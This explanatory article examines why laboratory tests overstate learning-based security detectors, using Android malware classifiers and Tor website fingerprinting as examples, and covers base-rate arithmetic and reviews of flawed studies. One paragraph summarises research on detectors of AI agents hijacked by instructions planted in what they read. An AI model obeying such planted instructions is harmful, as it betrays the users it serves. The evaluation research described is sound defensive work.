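# Closed-world evaluation in learning-based security: why laboratory tests overstate how well detectors work

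## How security detectors are tested, and what a closed world is

A learning-based security detector is a program that sorts data into categories, such as "malicious" and "harmless", using patterns an algorithm learned from labelled examples rather than rules an analyst wrote. App stores and antivirus companies use these detectors to find malware. Someone spying on an encrypted connection can use the same technique to guess what its user is reading. Researchers mostly test detectors in the laboratory on a fixed dataset, where scores above 90% are common. The scores often fall when the data come from a later date, another place or real users. In the strict sense, a closed-world evaluation is a test in which every case belongs to a class that was present in the training data. Many security researchers use the phrase more loosely for any test on narrow data from a single period.

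### Two detectors

Most of these programs use supervised classification. A developer supplies examples with their correct labels, and an algorithm fits a function that predicts the label from the example. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) describe malware classification as a function from X to Y. X contains feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe apps, and Y contains the possible labels.

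To classify an Android app, for example, the researcher's software unpacks it and records which permissions it requests, which system functions it calls and which web addresses its code contains. These are static features, meaning that the software extracts them without running the code. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on keeping malware classifiers up to date, describes them as a popular choice for that reason. The classifier then uses the features to label the app "malicious" or "harmless". Some classifiers instead name the malware family, a group of related malicious programs. A single feature is rarely enough to decide the label. As Barbero and colleagues note, a request to read the phone's contacts might look suspicious in a torch app but ordinary in a messaging app.

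The other running example is an attack on Tor, a network of volunteer-run servers, or relays, that lets people browse without revealing who they are. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, report that Tor has over 8,500 relays and over 3 million daily users. Traffic normally passes through three relays, with a layer of encryption for each. It goes from the client to an entry guard, then a middle node, then an exit node, and finally to the destination, according to *Circuit Creation, Entry Guard Selection (1000 foot view)*, part of the Tor Project's specification for the network.

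The entry relay's operator can see the user's internet address and that the user is using Tor, but not the destination. The middle relay only forwards encrypted traffic. The exit relay's operator can see the destination, and also the content if the website does not use encryption, but not who sent the request. According to the Tor Project's *About Tor*, this design prevents any single relay from linking a user to an activity.

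Website fingerprinting is a way round it. The attacker guesses which website a person is visiting from the timing, direction and volume of the encrypted traffic. Tor packs data into cells of 512 bytes each, so packet sizes give little away, but the attacker can still note when each packet passes and which way it goes. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*, write the resulting traffic trace as

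w = [(t₁, d₁), (t₂, d₂), …, (t_N, d_N)],

where tᵢ is the time of the i-th packet and dᵢ is +1 if it is outgoing and −1 if it is incoming. A sample record that Jansen and colleagues print has six cells, alternately outgoing and incoming, spread over about 13.4 seconds. A full page load produces far more, and pages differ in the number, size and order of the things they load.

To link users to the websites they visit, the attacker has to listen on the user's side, which means on the local network, at the internet provider, or at the entry relay. The attacker can't see the destination from there, so recordings of other people's traffic lack the labels needed for training. Traffic recorded at an exit relay can be labeled, because the first domain-name lookup on a circuit usually identifies the website. Yet Jansen and colleagues surveyed 28 fingerprinting datasets published since 2008 and found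 only one earlier study that had collected genuine traces this way. In the other studies, researchers recorded synthetic traces by having an automated browser visit a list of pages.

### The laboratory procedure

The usual experiment has the same five steps for apps and for web traffic.

1. Collect. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, describe AndroZoo, a common source of apps, which then held more than 11 million from 18 sources. Fingerprinting researchers crawl. Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, had an automated Tor Browser load each page four times per batch, pausing between visits, until they had 20 to 40 visits to every page.
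2. Label. A crawler's operator knows which page it requested, so the labels cost nothing. For apps, researchers mostly borrow the verdicts of antivirus scanners, which do not always agree. Arp and colleagues, in their own experiment, used malicious apps that at least ten scanners had flagged.
3. Split at random. One part of the data serves for training and the rest for testing. In cross-validation the researcher cuts the dataset into, say, ten parts, tests on each in turn after training on the other nine, and averages the results.
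4. Train. The algorithm adjusts its function until the outputs fit the labels of the training part.
5. Score. The researcher runs the finished classifier on the test part and compares its answers with the labels.

Researchers can choose among several measures in the last step. Suppose a test contains 100 malicious and 1,000 harmless apps, and the classifier flags 90 of the malicious ones and 20 of the harmless ones.

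| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers among all answers | 1,070 / 1,100 = 97.3% |
| Recall (true positive rate) | Sought cases that the classifier finds | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Harmless cases that raise an alarm | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |
| Precision | Alarms that are correct | 90 / 110 = 81.8% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 85.7% |

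Accuracy is the most impressive-looking measure but the least trustworthy. A program that labels every app harmless would reach 90.9% accuracy on this test while finding no malware. Precision falls as the cases a detector looks for become rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

Closed-world fingerprinting studies mostly report accuracy, which has risen sharply. According to Juarez and colleagues, the first fingerprinting attack on Tor succeeded 3% of the time with 775 pages, and two later teams exceeded 90% with 100 pages. Two of the newer attacks surveyed by Cui and colleagues reach 99.2% and 99.34%.

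A score from a random split predicts performance in use only if every case, in training, in testing and after deployment, is an independent draw from the same probability distribution over features and labels. Statisticians call such cases "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Barbero and colleagues observe that this condition often fails in security because malware authors keep altering their programs to escape detection. A random split cannot reveal the failure because it draws the training and test cases from the same collection, so the two sets resemble each other even if neither closely resembles next year's apps. With malware, it can also put newer samples in the training set than in the test set.

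### Closed and open worlds

The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* (2013) describes two test settings, the closed world and the open world. In a closed world, the classifier is tested only on traffic from pages that were in its training data, and it typically has to identify the page each time. This is supposed to represent people who use Tor only to visit a small set of censored pages. In an open world, the attacker tries to pick out a few pages of interest, called the monitored set, from a much larger number of other pages, some of which were not in the training data.

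The difference matters because an ordinary classifier can only choose among the classes it was trained on. Juarez and colleagues point out that theirs had no way to output "Unknown", so it matched any page outside its training set to the nearest trained page. This causes no errors in a closed world, where the right answer is always a trained page, but in an open world every unfamiliar page is a potential false alarm unless the designer adds a category for unmonitored pages or discards low-confidence guesses.

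Adding an "unmonitored" category makes a test open only if the unmonitored pages in the test were absent from training. Otherwise, the category is just one more class the classifier was trained on. Juarez and colleagues, for example, monitored four pages (Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter) and trained on these plus the rest of the 100 most popular sites. They then drew the unmonitored test pages from sites ranked 151 to 34,710, none of which were in the training data.

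Accuracy can be higher in the open world than in the closed world, although Cui and colleagues report that researchers generally regard the closed-world result as an upper bound. The Tor Project noticed that every study that had tried both settings, with the same method and number of pages, reported much higher accuracy in the open world. Its explanation is that recognising a handful of targets is easier than naming every page. The accuracy measure also raises the open-world score, because a classifier earns credit for each unmonitored page it correctly leaves unflagged, and those pages make up most of the test. The two percentages measure performance on different tasks, so the difference between them does not measure realism. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) therefore calls for precision and recall in open-world tests, with allowance for how rare monitored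 visits are.

An "open world" can consist of a few thousand homepages that the researchers crawled themselves. One widely used dataset in the survey by Cui and colleagues has 100 monitored pages with 100 visits each, and 10,000 unmonitored pages with one visit each. A test on this dataset meets the definition if some of the unmonitored pages stay out of training, but it is still narrow. Jansen and colleagues found the same weaknesses in every dataset they surveyed: only web traffic, simple automated browsing, mostly popular pages, and no informed estimate of how often people visit each one. Juarez and colleagues examined the logs of 80 paid volunteers in a simulated office and found that homepages of the 10,000 most popular sites made up 6.33% of what the volunteers visited. The volunteers were not Tor users, so the exact share may differ for Tor users, but a homepage crawl leaves out most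 of what people do on the web.

Such a test shows only that a classifier can cope with some unfamiliar homepages. Researchers can improve on it with the same basic design. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025) reports an open-world test drawn from the genuine traffic that Jansen and colleagues recorded. It has 100 monitored websites, and its test set includes 20,000 unmonitored traces from websites that were not in training.

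Malware raises a different difficulty because every app is either malicious or harmless, so nothing can fall outside the two classes. Read literally, the definition would make every two-class malware test a closed world, and everyday use as well, since new malware is still malicious. For the distinction to be useful, "class" has to mean the malware family. A test is then closed if all its malicious apps belong to families already present in training, even though its two labels cover every app. Such a test can miss a problem described by Barbero and colleagues, in which a new family is indistinguishable from harmless apps on the chosen features. The classifier will label that family harmless, and results on the old families give no warning of this. The problem is even more obvious for a classifier that names families, because the new family is not among the labels it can choose.

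### Missing classes, poor samples and change

Laboratory tests can differ from the world in more ways than by leaving out a class. In setting out the conditions for conformal prediction, a method that attaches guaranteed confidence levels to a classifier's answers, Barbero and colleagues list the closed-world assumption separately from exchangeability. Exchangeability is somewhat weaker than i.i.d. and requires that the order of the examples make no difference. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A family that accounts for one app in 100,000 will probably be absent from a training set of 10,000, even if the sampling was fair and nothing has changed since. Exchangeability can fail in a closed world because a user might visit only the 100 pages in the training set, but a month later, when the pages have new content.

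A separate fault, which Arp and colleagues call sampling bias, occurs when the collected data do not adequately reflect the population that the detector will face. An app drawn at random from AndroZoo comes from Google Play about 80% of the time, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten scanners flag come from Chinese markets. A careless researcher therefore collects harmless apps mostly from one market and malicious apps mostly from others, and a classifier can score well by distinguishing the markets. This can happen even when the data include every class and are up to date. Web crawls can be biased in a similar way. Tor users can receive a page in different languages depending on their exit relay, and Juarez and colleagues found that traces of ask.com's English page were about five times as large as those of the German page, the only version an earlier team had collected.

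A website's traces can change within days. The same researchers visited Google's German homepage 40 times between 14 and 16 February, and the trace sizes fell into two clearly separate groups. The larger traces came from the version of the page with a Valentine's Day drawing.

Statisticians describe such mismatches by which part of the distribution differs. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the standard definitions. Here, x stands for the features and y for the label.

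- Covariate shift is a shift in the inputs alone. P(x) changes and P(y|x), the probability of each label given the features, does not. Apps may start to call some system function more often, for instance, without this altering what the call implies.
- Prior probability shift is a shift in base rates. P(y) changes while each class keeps its usual appearance, so P(x|y) stays the same. Malware might grow from one app in a hundred to one in twenty.
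- Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in the relation between features and label. In the clearest case P(y|x) changes, so that a combination of features that used to mean "harmless" now often means "malicious".

The categories overlap. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* notes that a shift in base rates may also alter P(y|x), because if malware becomes rarer, the same suspicious feature is weaker evidence of it. None of the definitions requires time to pass, so a researcher can create a shift in base rates just by choosing the sample badly, for example by filling half the test set with malware.

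Security papers tend to call every kind of shift "concept drift". Barbero and colleagues do so openly, noting that it can be extremely difficult to say how much of a classifier's error each kind of shift has caused, and *ADAPT* does the same five years later. Cui and colleagues object, at least for fingerprinting. They argue that a news site that replaces its front page is still the same site, so most of what fingerprinting papers call concept drift is a shift in the inputs, which retraining on fresh traces can usually handle. They reserve "concept drift" for changes such as a major redesign. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because their own formula for concept drift covers any change in the joint distribution of features and labels, including a shift in the inputs. "Drift" alone is the safer word for change over time when nobody has established which kind it is.

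### Sommer and Paxson's argument

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson brought the phrase "closed world" into the debate about intrusion detection, the monitoring of networks for attacks, with *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They focused on anomaly detection, in which a system trains on normal traffic and raises an alarm at whatever departs from it. They set out to explain why network operators hardly used such systems, even though academics had published a great deal on them and machine learning was doing well in commerce and elsewhere.

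They argued that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Software that reads scanned letters is trained on examples of every letter, whereas an anomaly detector is trained only on normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspect. This is valid if the training data cover all normal behaviour, but on a real network they never do. Traffic varies so much between hours and between sites that unusual events are common and mostly harmless. Mistakes also do more harm than in commerce. A poor book recommendation barely affects a shop, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed attack can do serious damage. Even a correct alarm may show only that something was unusual, not what to do about it. Testing was also hard because privacy concerns kept researchers from getting realistic traffic.

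Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still be useful for the job. They advised researchers to choose a narrow, well-defined threat and to find out why a system gets its results as well as how good they are. Their argument relies more on reasoning and experience than on measurement, and it applies most strongly to systems that train on one class. A malware classifier, like the spam filters that Sommer and Paxson counted as a success, trains on examples of both classes. The objection applies less strongly there, because new malware families and changing software can still make the training data unrepresentative. Testing remains a concern, as Le (2026) finds in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* that careful studies still rank intrusion-detection algorithms in contradictory orders, and attributes this to differences in how the researchers set up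 their tests.

### Overstated threats and overstated protection

Fingerprinting is an attack, so inflated test scores make Tor look more dangerous to use than it is. For a malware classifier, which is a safeguard, they make users look safer than they are.

There is a reasonable case for testing attacks under favourable conditions. Juarez and colleagues report that the researchers behind the attacks say they want an upper bound, and that some attacker in some situation might satisfy their assumptions. An attacker who targets one person can try to copy that person's browser and connection, and a cautious designer may prefer to plan for the worst. This caution has a drawback, because most defences delay traffic or pad it with dummy packets, and Tor is already slow. The Tor Project complained that some researchers had declared defences broken based on tests in very small closed worlds, in one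 case of 128 pages. The Tor Project has a stake in the matter because it maintains the software, but its point about the size of those tests still holds.

That excuse does not apply to a malware classifier. An app store deciding how many other checks it can drop needs to know how well the classifier works under unfavorable conditions, which an upper bound does not show.

Laboratory tests can underestimate or overestimate defences against fingerprinting. A defence looks weaker than it would be in use when the test conditions are easy for the attacker. But Cui and colleagues note that researchers mostly test defences against attackers whose classifiers were ready beforehand, whereas a real attacker could record defended traffic and retrain. Testing this way would make a defence look too strong.

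## What false-positive arithmetic shows about rare targets

When its target is rare, a detector with a low false positive rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. If only one visit in 7,500 goes to a monitored page, a false positive rate of 2.6% produces about 195 false alarms for each correct one, even if the detector catches every monitored visit. Readers can calculate this ratio from the detector's recall, its false positive rate and the base rate, without running another experiment.

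### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Write b for the base rate, TPR for recall and FPR for the false positive rate. An alarm can arise in two ways. Either the case belongs to the sought class and the detector finds it, which has probability b × TPR, or the case is harmless and the detector flags it anyway, which has probability (1 − b) × FPR. Precision is the first as a share of both:

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

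This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, with the alarm as the evidence. It is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance that an alarm is correct divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after an alarm = b / (1 − b) × TPR / FPR

An alarm from a detector with 80% recall and a 2.6% false positive rate multiplies the odds that a case is a target by about 31. Most alarms are therefore correct if a tenth of all cases are targets, but not if only one in ten thousand is. Raising recall from 80% to 100% improves the odds by only a quarter, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold improves them tenfold.

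Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer break-ins. The fallacy is the common habit of ignoring the base rate when judging such probabilities. Axelsson's introductory example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

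Axelsson then imagined a small computer site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At the same false positive rate but with 70% recall, the share drops to 58%. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Based on research on power stations and paper mills, Axelsson suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

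Axelsson acknowledged that the two intrusions a day were a guess. Several published detectors of the time had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for this imagined site, while a few came close to the rate it needed. Axelsson concluded that proving detectors could not meet the standard would take as much further work as proving that they could.

### Four pages in a world of 30,000

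Juarez and colleagues made the same calculation for website fingerprinting in 2014. In their open-world test, with Google among the four monitored pages, recall stayed near 80% and the false positive rate settled at about 2.6% as they added unmonitored pages. Suppose that users visit 30,000 pages equally often. The base rate is then 4/30,000, or 0.0133%, and 3 million visits divide as follows:

- 400 visits go to monitored pages, and the classifier finds 320 of them.
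- 2,999,600 visits go to other pages, and the classifier wrongly flags 2.6% of them, or about 77,990.

Precision is 320 / (320 + 77,990), or 0.4%. An attacker who believed every alarm would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

This result depends heavily on the biased assumption that people visit all pages equally often. People visit Google far more often than the site ranked 30,000th. The assumption also makes the base rate fall whenever researchers add pages to a test, even though nobody's browsing habits have changed. Juarez and colleagues therefore took more realistic base rates from existing browsing logs of 80 people paid to work in a simulated office. The table applies the same recall and false positive rate to each base rate.

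| Visits that count as monitored | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Four homepages, if all 30,000 pages are equally popular | 0.013% | 0.4% |
| Four less popular pages, as often as in the logs | 0.5% | 13% |
| The four monitored homepages, as often as in the logs | 3.5% | 53% |
| Any page on the four monitored sites, as often as in the logs | 18.5% | 87% |

The paper reports a precision of 0.13% for the less popular pages, but its formula gives about 13%. The last row is hypothetical because the classifier was trained only on homepages.

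For the pages in the test, 53% is a fairer estimate than 0.4%. But few attackers would watch for visits to Google. Juarez and colleagues thought a more likely case was a government looking for readers of one entry on a whistleblower's blog. Even their "less popular" pages included sites ranked between 650 and 700 in the world, so the base rate for such a blog entry would probably be much lower than 0.5%. Assuming equal visits can therefore make the estimate too high or too low, depending on what the attacker is looking for.

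### Earlier attacks at low base rates

Wang (2020), in *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, proposed a measure that states the base rate openly. It is called r-precision, where r is the number of unmonitored visits for each monitored visit:

π_r = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r × FPR)

This is the earlier formula divided through by b, with one extra term, WPR. The wrong positive rate (WPR) is the share of monitored visits that the classifier matches to the wrong monitored page. These errors don't grow with r because they come from monitored visits. An r of 20 corresponds to a base rate of 4.8%, and an r of 1,000 to 0.1%.

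Wang complained that researchers who reported precision had calculated it from the raw counts in their test sets, which often held similar numbers of monitored and unmonitored traces. They had in effect assumed that r was about 1, meaning that about half of people's visits are to sensitive pages.

Wang retested seven earlier attacks on a new crawl, with 200 visits to each of the 100 most popular pages and one visit to each of 80,000 others. The best attack, a neural network called Deep Fingerprinting, had 94% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%. Its precision was 86% at r = 20 and 14% at r = 1,000, whereas the usual calculation would have given 99.5%. The other six attacks had precision between 7% and 70% at r = 20 and below 5% at r = 1,000.

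Wang estimated realistic values of r by having volunteers run a program that read their browser histories. With each site counted at most once per session, r ranged from 14 to 33 across the four reported histories for the 100 most popular pages. For 100 sites that various countries block, it ranged from 274 to 54,338, though the highest value came from a single visit. These values are only a rough guide because the volunteers were Wang's acquaintances and browsed without Tor.

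Wang also raised precision by discarding the classifier's low-confidence matches. For an attack called k-fingerprinting, precision rose from 2.4% to at least 86% at r = 1,000, while recall fell from about 90% to about 40%. The stricter version made no false positives on 80,000 unmonitored traces. Since that doesn't prove that the false-positive rate is zero, Wang used the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, about 1 in 21,000. The method worked much less well when all the pages came from Wikipedia and so resembled one another, with a precision of 0.8% at r = 1,000.

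A more recent result favours the attacker. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* reports 95.6% precision and 92.2% recall at r = 10, with genuine Tor traffic as the unmonitored class. The paper defends r = 10 as a benchmark because it separates good attacks from poor ones before false positives dominate the comparison. That is a fair reason to use it for comparing attacks, but results at r = 10 show little about how well an attack detects visits to rarely visited pages. The paper's figures for r = 1 and r = 10 imply a precision of roughly 20% at r = 1,000 with the same alarm threshold. A stricter threshold could raise precision but would lower recall somewhat.

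### How large a catalogue can an attacker cover?

Walsh, Barton and Kölsch (2025), in *Improved Open-World Fingerprinting Increases Threat to Streaming Video Privacy*, asked how many videos a platform can host before precision falls below a chosen level. Their attacker is an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider, who tries to recognise a video from the pattern of its encrypted traffic. They monitored 60 videos on Vimeo and tested their classifiers on 64,000 others. They trained and tested a new classifier 20 times for each method and averaged the results.

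If viewers choose videos uniformly at random, r is the number of unmonitored videos divided by 60. Walsh and colleagues ignored wrong positives, which were very rare, and rearranged Wang's formula to find the number of unmonitored videos:

N = (60 × TPR / FPR) × (1 / precision − 1)

At 50% recall, their best false positive rates were 0.0000008 for ordinary encrypted connections and 0.0000063 for Tor. These and the corresponding rates at 90% recall give the following limits.

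| Recall | Precision | Largest catalogue, ordinary connection | Largest catalogue, Tor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 4.2 million | 0.5 million |
| 50% | 50% | 37.5 million | 4.8 million |
| 50% | 10% | 337.5 million | 42.9 million |
| 90% | 50% | 1.5 million | under 0.1 million |

In 2023, Vimeo had about 150 million videos that were at least four minutes long, the length of the traffic recordings in the test. For a catalogue of that size, precision at 50% recall would be 20% on an ordinary connection and, by the same formula, about 3% over Tor. YouTube hosted around ten billion videos in 2022.

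These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The lowest false positive rate reflects about one false positive across all 20 trials, and a second would have halved the catalogue. The assumption of uniform viewing is also crude, since less than 4% of YouTube's videos account for almost 94% of its views. Walsh and colleagues defend this assumption for mass surveillance because the most popular videos change daily and sensitive videos may not be among them, but they accept that finding realistic base rates for videos remains a major problem.

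### What accuracy and ROC curves hide

A classifier can have high accuracy even when most of its alarms are false. In the example of 3 million visits, it labels 97.4% of visits correctly, but nearly all its alarms are false.

Many researchers report a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the alarm threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Each axis measures a rate within one class, so the curve looks the same whether targets make up half of all cases or one in a million. For rare targets, only the thin strip at the left edge, where the false positive rate is near zero, matters. Axelsson had to end the horizontal axis at a false positive rate of 0.01% to make that strip visible for the better detectors.

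In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that look for signs that an attacker has hijacked an AI agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each correct alarm. They also audited eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors, in which attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share.

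A low base rate can change which detector is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, a single detector has 57% precision, compared with 13% for an ensemble of several. The ensemble's false positive rate is 9.4 times as high, which at this base rate reverses the ranking that the paper's main results suggest.

Precision can also mislead when it is compared across test sets with different class ratios. The malware classifier in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, had a precision of 82% when one app in eleven was malicious. Its precision would be 98% on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, and only 31% if 1% of apps were malicious. A reader who saw these figures in three papers might think they described three different classifiers. The F1 score and the area under a precision–recall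 curve have the same defect because both depend on precision. Some researchers prefer the area under a precision–recall curve to AUROC for rare classes, but Abbasi and colleagues report both because that preference is disputed.

The solution is to recalculate precision from recall and the false positive rate at a shared base rate, or at several. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a benchmark for detecting phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Its test sets have five base rates between 0.05% and 5%.

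### Targeted attackers and second checks

Defenders of fingerprinting research can reply that real attackers don't search everyone's traffic for one rare page. An attacker who already has a suspect faces a higher base rate, and the possible destinations may be few. *How Unique is Your .onion?* (2017) uses a closed world to test attacks on onion services, which are sites people can reach only through Tor. It argues that an attacker could record fingerprints of every onion service. Walsh and colleagues make a similar point about film services that offer a few thousand titles and add new ones slowly.

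Defenders can also look where attacks are more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking for impostors only when a lot is at stake, such as before a large transfer. In one of its examples, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks, but would be about 8% if only 0.1% were.

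The reply is correct but incomplete, because suspecting a person doesn't tell the attacker how often that person visits a monitored page. Even a whistleblower probably visits mostly ordinary sites. The attacker can compensate by watching for longer. Wang estimated how well an attacker could identify people who visit sensitive pages after observing 1,000 page loads from each person. The stricter version of k-fingerprinting identified 99% of them if 1% of their page loads were sensitive, and 63% if 0.2% were, without falsely flagging anyone. The original version falsely flagged between 25% and 43% of people who never visited such pages, depending on how rare the sensitive visits were. However, Walsh and colleagues warn that a classifier's errors are not fully independent. For example, someone who opens the same harmless page every morning may trigger a false alarm each time if it resembles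 a monitored one.

A second check starts from a higher base rate because it examines only cases that have already caused an alarm. In the world of 30,000 equally popular pages, the odds of a target page begin at 1 to 7,499 and rise to about 1 to 244 after the first alarm. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would raise the odds to about 1 to 8, or 11% precision, but recall would fall to 64%.

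It is hard to make two checks independent when both use the same traffic. Juarez and colleagues added a verification step that discarded the classifier's low-confidence guesses. In their largest test, this reduced false positives from 647 to 235 without lowering recall. The false positive rate after verification was about 0.68%, which would give a precision of 1.5% if all pages were visited equally often and 81% for the four homepages at their logged base rate. The classifier was highly confident in many of the remaining false matches. Choosing easier targets may not help much either. In one large test in *k-fingerprinting* (2015), precision was 33% with the full monitored set and 35% without the half that the classifier was most likely to confuse.

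An attacker could check alarms against other evidence, such as login records or reports from an informant. Errors in that evidence are more likely to be independent of the classifier's errors, but every check takes time, and the original example produced about 78,000 alarms. Juarez and colleagues also wondered how much an attacker with that much background information would still need fingerprinting.

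### The error rates behind the arithmetic

The formula corrects only for the base rate. It uses the recall and false positive rate measured in the laboratory and assumes that each class will look the same in deployment. Axelsson already doubted that this assumption held for a large evaluation of intrusion detectors by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The organisers had included new attacks in the test, but Axelsson suspected that they had not varied the harmless background traffic enough to produce realistic numbers of false alarms.

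The kind of harmless cases matters as well as their number. Abbasi and colleagues kept the detector, its threshold and the 2% attack rate fixed, and found that precision varied between 3.9% and 11.7% when they changed only the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. Walsh and colleagues found that training a simpler classifier on traffic from another part of the world could raise the false positive rate fiftyfold. By their formula, an increase of that size would cut a catalogue limit of 37.5 million videos to 750,000.

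## What reviews of published studies found

Faults in experiments can also make laboratory error rates misleading. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from Arp and colleagues, who checked 30 published papers for ten common pitfalls, then re-ran published methods in four fields to see how some of the pitfalls affected the results. Other researchers have since done similar work on encrypted traffic, intrusion detection and language models.

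### Thirty papers and ten pitfalls

The papers appeared over ten years at four leading security conferences: ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and NDSS. Six covered malware detection, and four each covered network intrusion detection, website fingerprinting and finding vulnerabilities in code. The other twelve ranged from social network abuse to ad blocking.

Two of six researchers, all of whom had published on machine learning in security, read each paper independently. The two then compared their reviews in the presence of a third researcher, who could settle disputes, and resolved any remaining doubt in the paper's favor. The team changed its criteria twice and reassessed its finished reviews each time. Before disputes were settled, the reviewers' agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Values above 0.8 count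 as reliable.

| Pitfall | What it means | Papers marked "present" |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not adequately represent what the detector will face | 18 (60%) |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 17 (57%) |
| Laboratory-only evaluation | All tests are in the laboratory, with no discussion of practical limits | 14 (47%) |
| Inappropriate measures | The scores ignore constraints such as rare targets | 10 (33%) |
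| Spurious correlations | The classifier separates the classes by patterns unrelated to the task | 6 (20%) |
| Inappropriate baseline | There is little or no comparison with existing or simpler methods | 6 (20%) |
| Inappropriate threat model | The authors ignore attacks on the classifier itself | 5 (17%) |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable | 3 (10%) |
| Biased parameter selection | The final settings depend on the test data | 3 (10%) |
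| Base-rate fallacy | The authors ignore the rarity of the target when interpreting results | 3 (10%) |

Many more papers had a pitfall in part of their experiments. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping 73%. Laboratory-only testing, inappropriate measures and inappropriate threat models each affected more than half. Every paper had at least three pitfalls.

Data snooping is easy to commit by accident. Some researchers use the test set to choose features or settings before the final test. Others ignore dates and train on samples newer than those in the test set, or remove outliers using statistics from the whole dataset. A common mistake is to calculate the weight of each word or code fragment before splitting the data, which lets the test cases influence the features.

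Some of the lower counts are less reassuring than they look. The reviewers counted the base-rate fallacy only when authors misread their own results, so a paper could use a test set with far too much malware and not be counted. They also did not count a pitfall if the authors had narrowed their claims to account for it, so more than 14 papers may have tested only in the laboratory. The reviewers often could not judge whether a classifier relied on spurious correlations, because the authors had not tried to explain its decisions.

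*Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) is a shorter version of the study, with the same 30 papers and percentages. It made the findings better known.

### What the counts leave open

Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers by skimming ten years of conference papers for ones that used machine learning prominently, so they are not a random sample. Many of them are highly cited. Even in a random sample of 30, a count of 18 would be compatible with a true share between about 41% and 77%. The study shows that these faults are common in respected work, but it can't give an exact rate for the field.

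The counts also don't measure how much any fault changed a result. Sampling bias might raise a detector's recall by one percentage point or by thirty, and a reviewer usually can't tell which without correcting the fault and rerunning the experiment.

The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls found in them. A pitfall does less harm when the authors discuss it, because readers can allow for it. Some pitfalls are unavoidable. For instance, ethics may rule out testing an attack on real people. When a paper doesn't mention a pitfall, its authors may have missed it, or they may have known about it and left it out.

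Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of the researchers who wrote the 30 papers in their review. The 49 who replied had written 13 of the papers. All of them accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall. On average they named 2.77, while the reviewers had found at least three in every paper. Their agreement with the review on specific pitfalls averaged 63%. The true level of agreement could be lower, because people who were more sympathetic to the review may have been more likely to reply.

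The replies also suggest that knowing about a pitfall isn't enough to prevent it. Of the respondents, 92% thought laboratory-only testing was frequent in security papers, and 77% thought the same of the base-rate fallacy. Fewer than half thought the base-rate fallacy was easy to avoid, although avoiding it takes only a short calculation. When asked whether data snooping was easy to avoid, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed. Arp and colleagues took this as a sign that researchers lack a shared understanding of the problem.

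### Android malware from different markets

The four re-run experiments come from fields in which Arp and colleagues had published. They chose these experiments as examples, so the size of the effects may not be typical.

In the Android experiment, the false signal came from merging AndroZoo's harmless apps, mostly from Google Play, with its malicious ones, mostly from Chinese markets. If apps on Google Play often contain a link to play.google.com and apps elsewhere rarely do, the link correlates with the label "harmless" in the merged data, although it has nothing to do with whether an app is malicious. The algorithm gives the link weight because this reduces training errors. A random split reproduces the correlation in the test set, so the shortcut works there too. It fails on malware from Google Play, because the link makes the classifier more likely to label that malware harmless.

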